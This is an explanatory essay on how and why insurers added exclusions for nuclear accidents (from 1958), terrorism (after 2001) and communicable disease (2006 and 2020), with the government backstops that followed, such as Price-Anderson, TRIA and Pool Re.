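On 1 March 1958 insurers began attaching a long nuclear exclusion, the "broad form", to business liability policies. A short form followed on 1 June for family car and personal liability policies. PropertyCasualty360's *Nuclear Exclusion Clauses In Property Insurance Forms* (2012) dates the property insurers' exclusion to 1957.

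Butler's main reason for the liability exclusion was what he called "doubling up". Suppose, using invented sums, that an insurer pledges $500,000 to the pool, the most it thinks it can afford to lose on one reactor. It also insures the firm that made the reactor's pumps, the engineers who designed the building and the company that hauls the fuel, each for $1 million. If the reactor melts down and victims sue everyone involved, the insurer could owe $3.5 million, seven times what it meant to risk. With the exclusion on the other three policies, it would owe only $500,000. Without the exclusion, a prudent insurer would have pledged far less, or nothing, and the pool could not have reached $60 million.

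Reinsurers were even more exposed, because each took a share of many insurers' policies and would have had to pay for the same accident under many treaties. The pools also wanted these reinsurers' money, so pool members accepted a matching exclusion in their own reinsurance treaties, which left the reinsurers free to commit capacity to the pools instead. *Nuclear energy and insurance* (Francis, 1977) gives a similar explanation for Britain. Policies there concentrated liability on the reactor's operator, and ordinary property policies excluded radioactive contamination, because insurers could not otherwise control their maximum commitment.

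Primary insurers adopted the nuclear exclusion first, although such withdrawals often start with the reinsurance treaty. By Butler's account, reinsurers began to put the exclusion into all their treaties as soon as the primary insurers had acted. This probably spread it well beyond the pools' own members. An insurer outside the pools had pledged nothing to them and so had no doubled exposure to avoid, but if it left the exclusion out of its policies, it probably carried the nuclear risk without reinsurance.

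The nuclear pools also required members to hand over the risks from reactors and other high-hazard sites, so members could not keep the attractive ones for themselves. Earlier American liability pools had let members choose which risks to hand over. Those pools took in risks that their members were unwilling to carry, and they lost money.

In the model, M is the capital held against the peril and c is the profit lost to rivals. Each member's pledge had set M before any accident, while the shared clause and the pool's cover kept c small. Very few large power reactors were running yet, which must have made the exclusion even easier for customers to accept. In later cases, insurers often had to persuade customers to give up cover for a danger that was already part of their daily business.

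The pools sold their first policy a year before the liability exclusion, and annual policies sold just before March 1958 would have run without the clause into early 1959. Some insurers were therefore exposed twice, as they had feared, for up to two years. They could tolerate this because the reactors were few and mostly small.

### What the clause removed and what it kept

Butler remarks that the broad form could have been much shorter if its drafters had not wanted to leave so much cover in place. The form excludes nuclear losses outright only for certain dangerous activities. For most other businesses, the exclusion applies only if another source of payment exists.

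| Exposure | Ordinary business liability policy with the broad form |
|---|---|
| Operating a reactor | Excluded |
| Handling spent fuel or reactor waste | Excluded |
| Making reactor fuel, with more than 250 grams of uranium-235 on the premises | Excluded |
| Supplier's liability for nuclear damage to the reactor site | Excluded |
| Supplier's liability for nuclear injuries to the public, if a pool policy or federal indemnity also protects the supplier | Excluded |
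| The same liability at a US or Canadian site, if no such protection exists | Covered |
| Mining and refining unenriched uranium | Covered |
| Using and disposing of commercial isotopes | Covered |

The most important paragraph excludes a loss if the policyholder "is also an insured under a nuclear energy liability policy" issued by one of the pools. This applies to far more businesses than those that bought pool policies, because a reactor operator's policy also covered anyone else who might be liable, even the owner of an aircraft that crashed into the reactor. A pump maker could therefore lose nuclear cover under its own policy and gain it under the operator's at no charge. The exclusion still applies after the pool's limit has run out, so the ordinary insurer does not have to cover the rest. A companion paragraph excludes losses that the federal government has agreed to indemnify.

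McClure gives the example of a manufacturer whose faulty valve causes a nuclear accident. If the reactor has a pool policy, that policy covers the manufacturer, and the manufacturer's own product liability policy pays nothing because its nuclear exclusion applies. If the reactor has no nuclear cover of any kind, the manufacturer's own policy pays for injuries to the public and for damage to property outside the reactor site, but not for damage to the site itself.

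The drafters sorted the remaining activities by how dangerous the material was. Spent fuel is intensely radioactive and contains plutonium, so insurers wanted only the nuclear insurance pools to cover it. The clause treats laboratories that used gamma rays from spent fuel as nuclear facilities, but laboratories that used cobalt or X-ray machines kept their ordinary cover. Unenriched uranium is much less hazardous, and the clause does not exclude mining or refining it. Hospitals and factories kept cover for their isotopes, including those in gauges that measured cigarette length. All these businesses still had silent nuclear cover, meaning that their policies covered the risk because they did not exclude it. McClure reports that insurers' experience with isotopes was excellent.

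The property exclusion left householders worse off in one respect. A fire insurer pays if a nuclear accident sets a house alight but not if it contaminates the house. A family whose home is contaminated has to claim against whoever is liable for the accident, which can take much longer than claiming on its own policy. In 1966 Congress shortened this process for accidents that do substantial harm outside the nuclear site. It allowed the government to require operators and insurers to give up most of their legal defences, including the argument that nobody was at fault.

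Some policies never had the exclusion. McClure lists workers' compensation, accident, burglary and ocean marine insurance, along with two kinds of bond. Butler explains that some state laws do not allow a workers' compensation insurer to limit or divide the liability. The exclusion was also never approved for car liability insurance in New York or compulsory car liability insurance in Massachusetts.

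The replacement cover also had gaps. In 1968 the pools still refused to insure a power reactor's owner for income lost while the plant was shut. The owner might sue a negligent supplier for that loss, and the supplier could not insure itself against such a claim. McClure attributes this to a lack of insurance capacity. Fuel makers and research laboratories could buy pool cover, but the AEC chose not to extend the federal indemnity to them.

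### Windscale and other accidents abroad

In October 1957 a reactor caught fire at Windscale, a British nuclear site, and spread radioactive iodine over the surrounding farmland. The American liability exclusion followed less than five months later. The timing makes the exclusion look like a response to the fire. Kyrtsis and Rentetzi (2021) write in *From lobbyists to backstage diplomats* that major accidents did much to make nuclear liability insurance a pressing issue in the 1950s, and that most insurers knew of the dangers from Windscale and from an accident that year at Kyshtym in the Soviet Union.

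The dates do not support a large role for either accident in the decision to exclude. Kyrtsis and Rentetzi's own account, based on the archives of the reinsurer Swiss Re, describes European insurers treating the exclusion of nuclear risks from conventional policies as a priority in 1956. The American pools were also formed that year, and the Price-Anderson Act became law about five weeks before the fire. According to Batten's *A Significant Moment in the Development of Nuclear Liability and Compensation* (2011), a British insurance industry body reported in April 1957 that almost the entire British market was ready to cover reactors. By June the insurers had a scheme to cover them worldwide. The evidence of what insurers knew about Kyshtym is thin. Kyrtsis and Rentetzi point to publications that officials and businesspeople might have noticed.

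Windscale did not cost insurers anything that would explain a withdrawal either. The state-funded Atomic Energy Authority owned the site and, like the government, did not insure its plants. It banned the sale of milk from about 600 farms and paid dairy farmers roughly £50,000 for some three million litres that had to be thrown away. Farmers also complained of lower prices for their cattle and land, but the Authority was very reluctant to pay for anything except dairy products.

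The Windscale fire may still have made it easier to persuade doubtful brokers and regulators to accept the new clause in early 1958. Butler leaves the fire out of his chronology, and insurers would have needed to avoid doubling up even without it. The fire more plausibly influenced the later nuclear liability treaties, which Kyrtsis and Rentetzi mainly write about.

The European Commission's *The NTPL Insurance Market Today*, a study of nuclear liability insurance, notes that the atomic bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki shaped how insurers understood nuclear risk. Insurers had therefore seen what a nuclear reaction could do to a city, but they had not seen a reactor cause such damage or had to treat it as an insured loss.

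By the three dates set out earlier, this was anticipatory withdrawal. Insurers went on giving silent cover for about three years after the first credible warning if that warning was the study group's work in 1955, or for one year if it was the Brookhaven report. The first reactor losses of any size came later and were modest. McClure records about $1 million for an overheated core at Waltz Mills in Pennsylvania and nearly $2 million for another at Lagoona Beach in Michigan. The property pools paid for both.

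### Three Mile Island

The biggest test of the arrangement so far in the United States came in 1979, when one of the reactors at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which succeeded the AEC as the licensing agency, reports in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* that the pools had $140 million of liability cover available, and that money was on hand by the time the governor advised pregnant women and families with young children to leave the area. Adjusters advanced living expenses to evacuated families and asked them to return what they did not spend, and families returned several thousand dollars. The pools also paid lost wages to more than 600 individuals and families.

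Residents later brought a class action for economic losses, which the pools settled. Johnson notes that two years after the settlement, only about $2.3 million had reached people who had suffered losses, while the lawyers who arranged it had received more than $2.5 million. The last litigation ended in 2003.

The NRC puts the pools' total payments at about $71 million, including litigation costs. Johnson, citing an earlier NRC report, gives compensated losses of about $28 million. Legal costs and later payments probably explain some of the difference. Inflation may explain more of it, since the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the $71 million as in current dollars. On either figure, the accident used up no more than about half of the pools' cover, and the federal indemnity was not needed. It was a fair test of how quickly the pools could pay small claims,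 but not of how they would handle an accident on the scale that Brookhaven described.

The householders' exclusion was also in some doubt. According to PropertyCasualty360, several insurers told a trade magazine that they would pay if burglars or vandals struck a home whose owners had fled, because contamination had not directly caused the loss.

The pools' capacity did not shrink after the accident. The American pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, had a maximum limit of $140 million before the accident and raised it to $160 million at the next change, according to its published timeline. The pool's members had already worked out how much capital they could lose on one reactor, and the accident cost less than that.

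The accident did expose a weakness in the insurance of the plants themselves. The NRC feared that an owner might be unable to pay for cleaning up its own site, and it now requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site. The original American property pool no longer supplies this insurance. Reactor operators began forming their own mutual insurers in 1973, partly because the pools cooperated with each other and competed little for their business. One of these mutuals, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, had largely displaced the property pool by 2010.

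### The limits today

The liability cover from private insurers has grown from $60 million to $500 million for each site, but it is a smaller share of the total because reactor owners now fund the layer above it. Congress created this second layer in 1975. If the $500 million doesn't cover the damage from an accident, every owner of a large reactor must contribute, wherever the accident happened.

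According to the Congressional Research Service, reactor owners in 2025 could have to contribute up to about $158 million for each of 95 reactors, or roughly $15 billion in all. A possible 5 percent surcharge would bring the total for one accident to about $16.3 billion, including the $500 million of insurance. Owners need not pay more than $24.7 million per reactor in any year, so collecting the full amount would take between six and seven years, and victims of a very large accident might have to wait.

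For large reactors, the owners' contributions have replaced the federal indemnity promised in 1957. Johnson writes that enough reactors were running by 1982 to end that indemnity. If damage exceeds the cap, the Act leaves Congress to decide whether to pay more and specifies no source of funds. Reactors under 100 megawatts still have something close to the original arrangement. Their owners must carry between $4.5 million and $74 million of insurance, and the government covers damage above that, up to a total of $560 million. Congress has extended the Act to the end of 2065.

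### Is the cap a subsidy?

Critics say the cap spares the nuclear industry part of the cost of its worst accidents, giving it an unfair advantage over other energy sources. Taxpayers for Common Sense (2021), an American budget watchdog, calls the Act a major "legacy subsidy". In 1956, before the Act passed, Representative Chet Holifield of California was alone on the congressional committee in objecting to the plan as an uneconomic subsidy. Insurers largely accepted the term. Butler thought some kind of government "subsidy or protection" was implicit if nuclear power was to go ahead, and McClure described the indemnity, for which the government charged very little, as in effect a subsidy to a young industry.

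Defenders reply that, in return, victims have a guaranteed source of money and do not have to prove fault after a severe accident. Ordinary lawsuits might pay later or, if the operator is bankrupt, not at all. They add that the system has cost taxpayers little, and no accident has yet exceeded the first layer of insurance. In *The Price-Anderson Act* (2021), the Nuclear Regulatory Commission recommended that Congress keep the Act with only modest changes because it provides for prompt and fair settlement of claims. Holifield had changed sides by 1965, apparently persuaded that the industry had behaved responsibly and gained no unfair advantage.

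The defenders are right about what the Act has cost so far, but a guarantee has value to the company that holds it even if the company never uses it, just as a fire policy has value in a year without a fire. The critics' objection therefore still stands. The better defence is that victims gain enough from the Act to justify the subsidy, which is at least arguable.

Nobody can say with much confidence how large the subsidy is, because its value depends on the same probabilities that insurers could not estimate. The experts' estimates of these in the Brookhaven report differed by a factor of 10,000. Congress also lacked good damage figures when it extended the Act in 1965. The AEC had begun updating the Brookhaven report but told the committee only that damage would be no less than in the earlier study and might be substantially more. It released the working papers for the update in 1973.

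The 2011 Fukushima disaster suggests how much the cap might leave unpaid. Three reactors released radioactivity, and the Japanese government had to provide money. Damage to the public has exceeded $90 billion, according to media reports that the Congressional Research Service cites. The Service calculates that liability for a similar accident at three American reactors would be capped at $47.8 billion.

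## Terrorism: excluded within months of 11 September 2001

American insurers went on covering terrorism in ordinary policies after two costly attacks in the 1990s. In February 1993 a truck bomb in the garage of the World Trade Center in New York killed six people. In April 1995 a bomb at the federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168. On the day of the 2001 attacks, Insurance Journal put the insured losses at $510 million and $125 million respectively. The Oklahoma City figure would have been higher if the federal government, which owned the building, had not self-insured.

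The association of state insurance regulators (NAIC 2023) gives several reasons why underwriters ignored the peril even after these bombs. Past losses were fairly small. Hurricane Andrew, six months before the garage bomb, had cost insurers at least thirty times as much. Data were also scarce, terrorists cause damage deliberately, and an attack concentrates the losses in one place. Only the small losses explain why insurers kept the cover. The other reasons are arguments for excluding terrorism, and they were as good in 1993 as in 2001.

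Insurers could not have counted on their war exclusions, because a federal appeals court had ruled in 1974 that such a clause did not apply when hijackers blew up a Pan Am airliner.

### Britain withdrew after a similar loss

In April 1992 the Provisional IRA, which was fighting British rule in Northern Ireland, set off a large bomb outside the Baltic Exchange in London's financial district. PropertyCasualty360's *Here are the 10 worst terrorist attacks of all time* (2014) puts the insured property loss at $883 million, against $822 million for the garage bomb in New York. Its New York figure is about 1.6 times Insurance Journal's, probably because it is adjusted for inflation. By these figures the two losses were nearly equal, but in Britain reinsurers stopped covering terrorism, and the insurers that depended on them could not bear the risk alone.

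The most likely reason is that British insurers expected more bombs. The IRA had been attacking the mainland since the 1970s, but Mondaq's *Pool Re and terrorism risks in the UK* explains that it had usually targeted people and switched to destroying property with the Baltic Exchange bomb. *Government-guaranteed insurance against systemic risk*, by the OBR, Britain's fiscal watchdog, says that other IRA attacks in the early 1990s helped to destabilise the market. Underwriters in London could reasonably expect another large claim within the policy year, while those in New York had seen one attack by a small group. Another huge IRA bomb did explode in 1993. The British market was also much smaller, so a loss of the same size hurt it more.

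Accounts differ on how far British insurers had withdrawn terrorism cover before Pool Re, a reinsurer, was set up to take over the risk. Pool Re writes that most insurers had withdrawn it. Mondaq describes exclusion only as a possibility, which might have forced some businesses out of London. Insurers had probably made clear that they would exclude terrorism as policies came up for renewal, and the scheme probably began before many customers had lost their cover.

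Under the scheme, insurers kept terrorism cover in their policies for commercial property on the British mainland and passed the risk to Pool Re, a mutual company. The government backed the scheme under the Reinsurance (Acts of Terrorism) Act 1993. Pool Re pays claims first from its own reserves and then from the reinsurance it buys commercially. The Treasury, in return for a premium, guarantees to pay any remaining claims in full (Pool Re, 2024). Pool Re has paid more than £1.25 billion, adjusted for inflation, for 17 attacks, and has never called on the guarantee.

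Ordinary British policies no longer cover terrorism as standard. Pool Re has been consulting the market on whether to make this cover standard again for small and medium-sized businesses.

### From the attacks to 1 January 2002

The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers about $50 billion by early estimates. Thomas, in *Exclusion of Terrorist-Related Harms From Insurance Coverage*, compares this with the largest earlier man-made loss, the 1988 explosion of the Piper Alpha oil platform, at $3 billion. In an industry breakdown that Thomas cites, property claims made up only 22 percent of the losses, business interruption 26 percent, life insurance 16 percent, workers' compensation 10 percent, and aviation and other liability 22 percent. An insurer that had considered terrorism separately in each class would have missed most of its combined exposure.

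A few insurers took first steps towards refusing the claims as war losses, but according to IRMI they soon gave up. The industry paid the claims and then tried to limit its future losses.

| Date | Days after the attacks | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 11 September 2001 | 0 | The attacks |
| 8 November 2001 | 58 | ISO files terrorism exclusions across the country |
| 29 November 2001 | 79 | The House of Representatives passes a federal backstop |
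| 20 December 2001 | 100 | The Senate adjourns without passing one |
| 21 December 2001 | 101 | The NAIC endorses a narrower ISO exclusion |
| 1 January 2002 | 112 | Most reinsurance treaties expire, and the exclusion takes effect in most states |
| 26 November 2002 | 441 | The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act becomes law |

Some accounts put ISO's filing in October or mid-November. The date of 8 November comes from ISO's own announcement.

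Reinsurers moved first. Well before the January renewals, when most of their exclusions took effect, they told insurers that they would renew only if terrorism was excluded. They had borne about two-thirds of the loss and did not need a regulator's permission to change their contracts. ISO (2001) named the coming lack of reinsurance as one reason for its filing, along with threats of further attacks and doubt about what Congress would do. In excluding nuclear accidents, reinsurers had followed the primary insurers.

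Richard Hillman of GAO testified in February 2002 that the figure of 70 percent for treaties expiring on 1 January was difficult to confirm, though industry sources agreed that a majority had expired then. A survey by New York's insurance department, which Thomas cites, gives a better idea of the effect. The insurers that replied wrote 89 percent of the state's commercial insurance, and 83 percent of those insurers reported that their reinsurers were excluding or limiting terrorism. GAO found that reinsurers still covered some smaller risks in places where an attack seemed unlikely.

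A shortage of capital can't fully explain the exclusions. Woodall reported in January 2002 that reinsurers had raised about $25 billion in new capital since the attacks. They still excluded terrorism from most new treaties, and they did not know how to estimate the next loss.

The largest customers lost their cover before regulators had approved any standard clause. One real estate firm, which spoke to GAO anonymously, had a $1 billion policy that included terrorism until the policy expired in October 2001. It then found only one insurer willing to quote for terrorism, for at most $25 million. A Houston broker recalled in Insurance Journal that very broad exclusions began to appear on surplus lines policies soon after the attacks. ISO's clause mattered mainly for small and medium-sized businesses, because regulators in most states had to approve their policies.

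Those businesses lost cover gradually. Insurers generally had to give 30 to 60 days' notice before changing a policy at renewal, and GAO thought they could take a year to pass on an exclusion that a reinsurer had imposed in a day. Early in 2002, many insurers still covered terrorism with little reinsurance, and GAO warned that a second attack then could have bankrupted some that were otherwise healthy.

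Judged by the three dates used earlier, this was a loss-driven withdrawal. If the 1993 bomb was the first credible warning, American insurers continued to give silent cover for nearly nine years after it.

### The $25 million threshold

ISO's first version excluded all terrorism, however little damage it did. IRMI pointed out that it would have applied if a member of one political party threw a brick through a window of the opposing party's headquarters. Some state regulators feared that insurers would use it to refuse claims from victims of hate crimes. As hope of a federal law faded in December, the NAIC helped ISO and the states agree on a clause that excluded only larger attacks.

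Under the revised clause, the property exclusion applies when an attack causes more than $25 million in insured damage, including lost income at the damaged premises. The total includes losses to every insurer's customers in the United States and Canada, and related attacks within 72 hours count as one. For liability policies, the total includes damage anywhere in the world, and the exclusion also applies if the attack kills or seriously injures 50 or more people.

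Once an attack passes either threshold, the exclusion removes cover for the whole loss, whereas under an ordinary policy limit the insurer still pays up to the limit. Suppose a bomb damages a street of shops and offices, including a café with $40,000 of broken windows. The café's insurer pays as usual if the total insured damage is $24 million, but pays nothing if it is $26 million. The café's owner can't know whether the policy applies until somebody has added up all the other losses. Thomas argues that the cost of settling such questions would seriously erode the savings from the exclusion and might exceed them.

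The $25 million threshold was meant to protect insurers' solvency. NAIC officials told GAO that a loss of that size to a single insurer would threaten 886 companies, about 44 percent of those writing commercial property and casualty insurance. But the clause counts the total damage to all insurers' customers, and several companies would often share a $25 million loss, so the threshold was lower than the solvency argument required. Both of the 1990s bombings would have exceeded it, with Oklahoma City's losses five times the threshold, and insurers had paid for those without changing their policies. Regulators in New York and California objected that the threshold was too low, and GAO noted that many city buildings were each worth more than $25 million.

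After the anthrax letters, and amid fears of worse attacks, ISO set no threshold for excluding nuclear, chemical and biological attacks. The exclusion applies to any terrorist use of nuclear materials. For chemical and biological agents, it depends on what the attackers did or seem to have intended. If they post anthrax, or bomb a depot to release the poison inside, the policy pays nothing, however small the loss. If the release seems to be an unintended result of the bombing, the usual threshold applies.

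ISO also made the war exclusion much broader in the same endorsement, although war had not caused the 11 September losses. Until then, general liability policies had excluded war only where the policyholder had taken on the liability by contract.

### Where cover survived

Nearly every state forbids workers' compensation insurers to exclude particular causes of injury, so employees were still covered for injuries from terrorism at work. Insurers could only charge employers more or refuse to insure them.

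Fire was the other large exception. GAO reported that about 30 states required property insurers by law to pay for fire damage whatever its cause, and IRMI listed 29. If terrorists blew up an insured building in one of these states, the insurer could refuse to pay for the blast damage but had to pay for damage from the fire that followed, though not for income lost because of the fire. This exception mattered a lot because estimates suggested that fire had caused a substantial part of the damage at the World Trade Center.

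Terrorism exclusions affected homeowners less than businesses. The NAIC's endorsement applied only to commercial insurance, and Insurance Journal (2002) reported that Arkansas allowed no terrorism exclusions on personal policies and Wisconsin generally approved none.

Sources disagree about which states refused the commercial exclusion, mainly because they describe different weeks. The Insurance Journal list, compiled in the first days of January, shows that California had refused, Texas was reviewing the clause, and Connecticut and Wyoming were waiting for Congress. Woodall counted 44 approvals by 10 January. In February IRMI counted 45, with California and New York refusing and approval expected in Florida, Georgia and Texas. GAO also counted 45 on 22 February and named the same five states as not having approved, but noted that some were still deciding. The NAIC's later summary says only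 that the five did not approve. So by February two states had clearly refused, three had not decided, and Connecticut and Wyoming must have approved. Florida evidently decided to refuse, since it was still banning terrorism exclusions after the federal Act passed.

The five states made up more than 35 percent of the American commercial insurance market, but it is unclear how much of their business the exclusion failed to reach. All five exempted large, sophisticated buyers from their rules on policy wording, and many of those buyers may already have renewed without terrorism cover.

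### Did the exclusions hold up building?

In January 2002 there was little sign of economic damage. Woodall found that banks were still lending to customers without terrorism insurance, though some charged them slightly more, and that federal bank regulators had seen no fall in lending. The White House asked business leaders for hard evidence. Karl Rove, President George W. Bush's chief political adviser, said, "The world was supposed to collapse on December 31 and we're still around."

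But few primary policies had come up for renewal by then. GAO collected cases the following month. A New York contractor could not find terrorism cover at any price for a planned 30-storey apartment building, and its bank would not lend without it. The lender to a large midwestern mall bought $100 million of terrorism cover and demanded the $750,000 premium from the owners, who obtained a temporary court order against the demand. A prospective buyer of a major property had budgeted $750,000 for all the building's insurance but received a quote of $6 million for $300 million of terrorism cover, and the purchase fell through.

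The owner of an office building on the East Coast had previously paid $60,000 for $80 million of cover that included terrorism, or 0.075 percent of the sum insured. The $6 million quote was 2 percent, for terrorism alone. If that price covered only expected claims, it would imply that terrorists would destroy the building about once every fifty years. Few people could have believed that of most office buildings, so much of the price must have been a charge for uncertainty and scarce capacity.

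The cases are weaker evidence. GAO heard consistent explanations but could not check each case independently, and its sources included property owners with an interest in federal help. The Real Estate Roundtable, a property industry trade group, was also gathering evidence for GAO's study.

The largest figure in the debate was $15.5 billion of new real estate projects said to be waiting for terrorism insurance. Insurance Journal cites it alongside Bush's argument, from May 2002, that a terrorism bill would stimulate a sluggish economy. The article introduces the figure only with "it was reported" and does not explain who counted the projects. Even if the count was accurate, $15.5 billion was the value of the projects, not the cost of delaying them. Some might have stalled anyway in a weak economy, and a developer short of tenants had an incentive to blame the lack of insurance.

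The Consumer Federation of America, which opposed a broad backstop, concluded in August 2002 that terrorism cover was available in most cases and that its scarcity had virtually no effect on lending. Groups representing insurers and their customers replied that the available cover was limited and too expensive for most buyers.

The head of the surplus lines trade association told Insurance Journal that very few policyholders bought terrorism cover once insurers had to offer it, mostly because they did not think they were exposed enough to justify the premium. This is weak evidence that the lack of cover had not been holding back business in general, since more of them would presumably have paid if it had. The harm was probably real but mainly limited to large buildings in big cities whose lenders insisted on terrorism insurance. The $15.5 billion is best treated as an unverified estimate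 of how much building was affected, not as a measure of what the exclusions cost the economy.

### The Terrorism Risk Insurance Act

Bush signed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act on 26 November 2002, almost eleven months after most terrorism reinsurance had ended. The Act voided the terrorism exclusions in most existing commercial policies, so far as they applied to attacks the Act covered. It also required insurers to offer terrorism cover on materially the same terms as the rest of the policy.

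The Act required insurers to offer terrorism cover, but customers did not have to buy it. Each insurer sent its policyholders a notice with a price, and they had 30 days to accept. If they refused, the insurer could restore the exclusion that had been in force on 26 November. The Act did not set the price. Premiums ranged from nothing to 25 percent of the cost of the whole policy, and the highest were common in New York and Washington. Thomas found that many businesses still thought the cover too expensive in 2003, and that insurers were still using exclusions for that reason.

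In return, the government promised to share large losses. Under the original terms, an insurer paid a deductible based on its previous year's premiums, and the government paid 90 percent of the rest. Suppose an insurer with a deductible of $100 million owed $600 million after an attack. It would pay the first $100 million and 10 percent of the remaining $500 million, or $150 million in total, and the government would pay $450 million. The federal share is now 80 percent, so the same insurer would pay $200 million. The programme caps total payments at $100 billion a year. The government can recover its money afterwards through a surcharge on policyholders, whereas Pool Re pays for its guarantee in advance.

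An attack counts under the Act only if the Treasury Secretary certifies it. At first it also had to be the work of foreign terrorists, which would have ruled out the Oklahoma City bombing, but Congress dropped that condition in 2007. The Act restored terrorism cover only among primary insurers. Reinsurers remained free to exclude terrorism, and Insurance Journal reported that insurers selling high limits above ordinary policies, who depended heavily on reinsurance, were still excluding it too.

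The programme was meant to last three years while the private market recovered. Congress has renewed it four times, most recently in 2019, and it now runs to the end of 2027. Hemenway (2026), in *Full Senate Passes Measure to Reauthorize Federal Terrorism Insurance Backstop*, notes that no certified attack has triggered it.

The House voted 373 to 15 on 29 June 2026 to extend the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act (TRIA) to 2034, according to Roundtable Weekly's *House Passes Seven-Year TRIA Reauthorization* (2026). The House bill would double the smallest loss that the Treasury can certify, from $5 million to $10 million, from 2029. Even after certification, the government pays only if insured losses exceed a separate trigger, which Casualty Actuarial Society (2026) gives as $200 million. The Senate passed its own extension to 2034 by unanimous consent on 28 September. The two bills differ, and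 Recamara's *Insurers press Congress to settle TRIA differences before year-end* (2026) reported the next day that the chambers still had to agree on a single version.

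## Communicable disease: excluded after SARS in the United States and more widely after COVID-19

American insurers had a standard virus exclusion thirteen years before COVID-19 closed their customers' businesses. Many British insurers were still selling disease cover when the pandemic began, and the London market wrote most of its exclusions in the spring of 2020. Both markets had seen the same warnings and differed mainly in what their policies originally covered.

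### The 2006 exclusion

SARS, a respiratory disease caused by a coronavirus, spread from southern China in 2003. It infected about 8,000 people, killed nearly 800 of them and emptied hotels across East Asia. Insurers' losses were small compared with those from a hurricane. The best-known payment, about $16 million, went to the hotel group Mandarin Oriental. A strain of bird flu, H5N1, then began to kill people in Asia. In January 2006, the insurance broker Marsh sent clients a report, *Avian Flu*, that reviewed the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968 before discussing the new strain.

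ISO filed its exclusion on 6 July 2006 and proposed that it take effect on 1 January 2007. Podoshen (2006) explained the filing to insurers in *New Endorsements Filed to Address Exclusion of Loss Due to Virus*. Under the endorsement, a commercial property policy pays nothing for loss or damage caused by any virus, bacterium or other microorganism that can make people ill. This applies to buildings and their contents, lost income, and losses from closures ordered by the authorities. ISO drafted a matching form for small-business policies. Insurance Journal (2006) reported that a smaller drafting organisation, the American Association of Insurance Services, filed a very similar clause in November 2006 with an avian flu pandemic in mind.

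Property policies already excluded pollution, including "contaminants", but ISO noted that some courts applied these exclusions narrowly. It expected claims for spoiled goods, such as milk containing listeria, cleaning buildings, and income lost in the meantime. In a pandemic, lost income would be by far the largest of these claims.

In the model used earlier, c, the profit an insurer loses to rivals by excluding a peril, must have been close to zero for viruses. A standard American policy covers lost income only if physical loss or damage to property has interrupted the business. Few customers can have expected a virus to qualify, so few would have changed insurers over the new clause. The common form also meant that insurers did not have to draft their own, which may be why this exclusion spread and the one for nanotubes did not.

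If SARS is taken as the first credible warning, American insurers gave silent cover for about four years afterwards, if at all, and excluded the peril well before COVID-19. State insurance regulators who collected data in 2020 found that 83 percent of commercial policies with business interruption cover excluded viruses, and that 98 percent required physical loss. The gaps were mostly in larger companies' policies, which typically lacked the ISO exclusion, according to Miller Friel's *Who Is Winning The Covid-19 Insurance Coverage Fight?* (2021). Miller Friel is a law firm that acts only for policyholders.

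### What ISO told the regulators

ISO explained the exclusion to regulators by writing that property policies "have not been a source of recovery" for contamination by disease-causing agents. Policyholders' lawyers have attacked this statement ever since. A regulator might reasonably ask for a lower premium or refuse the clause if an exclusion removes cover that customers have been paying for, but would have no reason to object if it only spells out what the policy already meant.

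California Pizza Kitchen (2023) and other policyholders argued in a brief to the California Supreme Court that ISO had created the exclusion in response to losses the industry had already suffered. Some older case law supported them. *State courts not jumping on the federal bandwagon* (Hauser, 2021) describes two federal appeals rulings from before the pandemic under which contamination could count as property damage if it made a building uninhabitable or useless. Stempel and Knutsen (2020) argue that courts had generally read "physical loss or damage" more generously than the first COVID-19 rulings suggested. On this view, some policies did cover a virus in the building, and ISO removed that cover while telling regulators that it had never existed.

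Some policyholders asked courts to hold insurers to ISO's statement under a doctrine called regulatory estoppel. Under it, an insurer that wins approval for a clause by describing it one way can't later enforce it another way. Gfeller Laurie, a law firm that followed the early cases, reports that one court refused because courts applying Texas law had rejected the doctrine.

Insurers reply that their policies had always required physical damage, that a virus on a table causes none, and that the exclusion merely prevented arguments about it. This defends ISO's sentence fairly well, because the sentence was about disease, not contamination in general, and one hotel group's insurance recovery after SARS is weak evidence about standard American policies. But ISO was less sure than the sentence implies, since it conceded in the same document that people might disagree about whether a virus had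 damaged property. It would have been more accurate to tell regulators that the cover was uncertain and that the exclusion settled the question in insurers' favour.

### Why British insurers kept disease cover

Many British business interruption policies had a disease clause. It paid for income lost because of a notifiable disease (one that doctors must report to the authorities) within a set distance of the business, typically 25 miles. The property did not have to be damaged. This affirmative cover was useful to a hotel with an outbreak of Legionnaires' disease or a restaurant nearby.

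That probably explains most of the difference from the United States. An American insurer that adopted the 2006 form removed cover that most of its customers didn't know they might have. For a British insurer, c was much higher, because it would have had to delete a benefit printed in the policy while its rivals kept offering it.

British underwriters also seem to have thought of disease as a local problem. In court, insurers argued that a few cases near a pub could not have caused a national lockdown. If they had believed this when they sold the policies, they would have seen the radius in the policies as a firm limit on their exposure and had no reason to add up what a pandemic could cost them. Some insurers had been more careful. One wording in a sample that the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, collected for the litigation capped cover for closures by the authorities at £25,000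 and excluded notifiable disease at the premises.

### The exclusions of 2020

The World Health Organization declared a pandemic on 11 March 2020. By 25 March, two weeks later, the LMA had a disease exclusion for property policies, LMA5393. ISO had taken about four times as long to file its terrorism exclusion after the 2001 attacks, though the LMA's clauses need no approval. LMA5393 also applies to every coverage extension in the policy (Lloyd's Market Association, 2020), and British insurers had put their disease cover in these extensions.

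A version for reinsurance treaties, LMA5394, followed on 30 March (Lloyd's Market Association, *Communicable Disease Exclusion (Property Treaty Reinsurance)*, 2020). By 18 May the LMA had published a dozen clauses for different kinds of insurance, including marine, construction, liability and political risk. The first was a coronavirus exclusion from underwriters of personal accident insurance. Insurance Times reported that underwriters wanted the exclusions because the disease was affecting every country in the same way at the same time, so they could not protect themselves by choosing which risks to accept.

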